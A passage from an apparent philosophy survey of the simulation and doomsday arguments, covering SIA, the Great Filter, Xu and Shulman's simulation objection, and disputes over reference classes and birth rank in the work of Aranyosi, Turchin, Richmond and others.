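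When we consider our total evidence, facts that real and simulated people share don't help us determine which we are. Turchin and colleagues mention some facts that might. If consciousness takes a lot of resources to simulate and serves no purpose, most simulated people may lack it, so being conscious would be evidence of being real. But simulators might prefer interesting lives, so an exceptional position in history would be evidence of being simulated. They give Elon Musk as an example of someone who might reason this way. Using all our evidence could raise or lower the probability that we are simulated, and nobody has good estimates of how much.

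A successful doomsday lottery would support Aranyosi's conclusion that we are not simulated but undermine the conclusion that humanity will survive, since we would probably be real only because humanity probably has no long future. Richmond does not ultimately recommend this position, and holds that we can and should avoid accepting either argument. That view leaves Aranyosi without support for near-certainty that humanity will survive or that we are real.

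### Simulations and the Great Filter

SIA removed the doomsday shift in the three-world example, but that example contained only one civilisation. In 2010 Katja Grace argued that SIA produces its own doomsday argument once we count other civilisations and account for the fact that we see none of them.

Something must prevent most stars from giving rise to civilisations that spread through space. This obstacle, usually called the Great Filter, may come before or after our stage of development. SIA favours theories on which many civilisations reach our stage, because more observers are then in our position. If many reach it but none are visible, nearly all must fail later.

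Xu, in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, a 2021 post based on interviews with Carl Shulman, expresses this using the probability that a star produces a civilisation at our level and the probability that such a civilisation goes on to expand between galaxies. Suppose that the product of the two is about 10⁻¹⁰ and that, before applying SIA, the first is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1. There is then a 10% chance that the first is above 0.1. SIA weights each possibility by the number of civilisations at our level, which raises this chance to 90%. In all those cases, a civilisation like ours has less than one chance in a billion of expanding. The model is simplified, since civilisations that were too common would have neighbours close enough to notice.

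Xu and Shulman object that this counts only observers who arise naturally. An intergalactic civilisation that used a small fraction of its resources for simulations might create a trillion times as many observers in our apparent position as would exist under a late filter, where civilisations are common but all fail early. SIA would then favour a future of expansion and simulation over a late filter by a trillion to one. Someone who gave that future a prior probability of only one in a million would still end up about 99.9999% confident of it.

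A thirder would face the same pressure. It rules out Bostrom's recommendation to divide belief roughly evenly among his three alternatives, because only one of them contains vast numbers of people in our apparent position. Xu and Shulman do not endorse SIA and prefer Stuart Armstrong's approach, which concerns decisions. They argue only that someone willing to use SIA to predict doom has no good reason not to use it to argue that we are simulated.

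On this view, human civilisation survives and expands, but we are simulated by it, so only Aranyosi's first conclusion holds. The second, that we are not simulated, cannot simply be added. If you learned that you were not simulated, the simulated observers would drop out of the count, SIA would again favor worlds with many natural civilisations at our stage, and the late filter would return. Being real would then be a reason to expect that humanity will fail to expand.

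### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this disagreement concerns the reference class. Turchin and colleagues apply doomsday reasoning within a single simulation, but elsewhere in the same paper they recommend comparing yourself with everyone interested in the simulation argument. In his draft, Turchin prefers the class of people who know about the doomsday argument. Such a small, recent class makes the predicted end much earlier, perhaps the middle of this century, but that may only be the end of interest in the argument. It is hard to see how to choose between these classes and the more robust ones that Richmond wants.

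Writers also disagree about whether an apparent birth rank is evidence at all for someone who may be simulated. One might try to do without birth rank, as Bradley Monton did in a version of the doomsday argument that Richmond discusses. Monton replaces it with a property such as being alone in a particular house in Lexington, Kentucky, during a particular minute in 2002. If the same number of people have this property whether the human total is small or large, learning that you have it favors the smaller total as strongly as learning your rank would.

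Darren Bradley replied that the property has to be one that somebody would have even in the smaller population, so if you know you have it, you already know roughly where you are in the order of births. Richmond adds that without evidence about your birth rank, the argument supports a small past population as readily as a small future one. Timothy Chambers had parodied the ordinary doomsday argument in this way, and named the parody after Bishop Ussher, who dated the Creation to 4004 BC. Richmond thinks the parody fails against the ordinary argument because we have good evidence of a long human past. A person who may be simulated has weaker evidence, since that past may be part of the simulation.

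The writers also disagree about whether our existence is evidence for worlds with more people. In the three-world example, neither answer made both of Aranyosi's conclusions almost certain, and none of these writers offers a way of reasoning that does.

Few of these writers discuss Aranyosi's paper. Turchin and colleagues reply to it only briefly, and Turchin's draft covers it in half a sentence. Lewis's abstract only lists it, and Richmond's 2017 abstract does not mention it. Bostrom's website, *The Simulation Argument*, includes Lewis's paper in its survey of the debate but not Aranyosi's. In January 2025 the record for Aranyosi's paper in PhilPapers, an index of philosophical work, showed 246 downloads and no citations, although Lewis and Turchin had both cited it by then.
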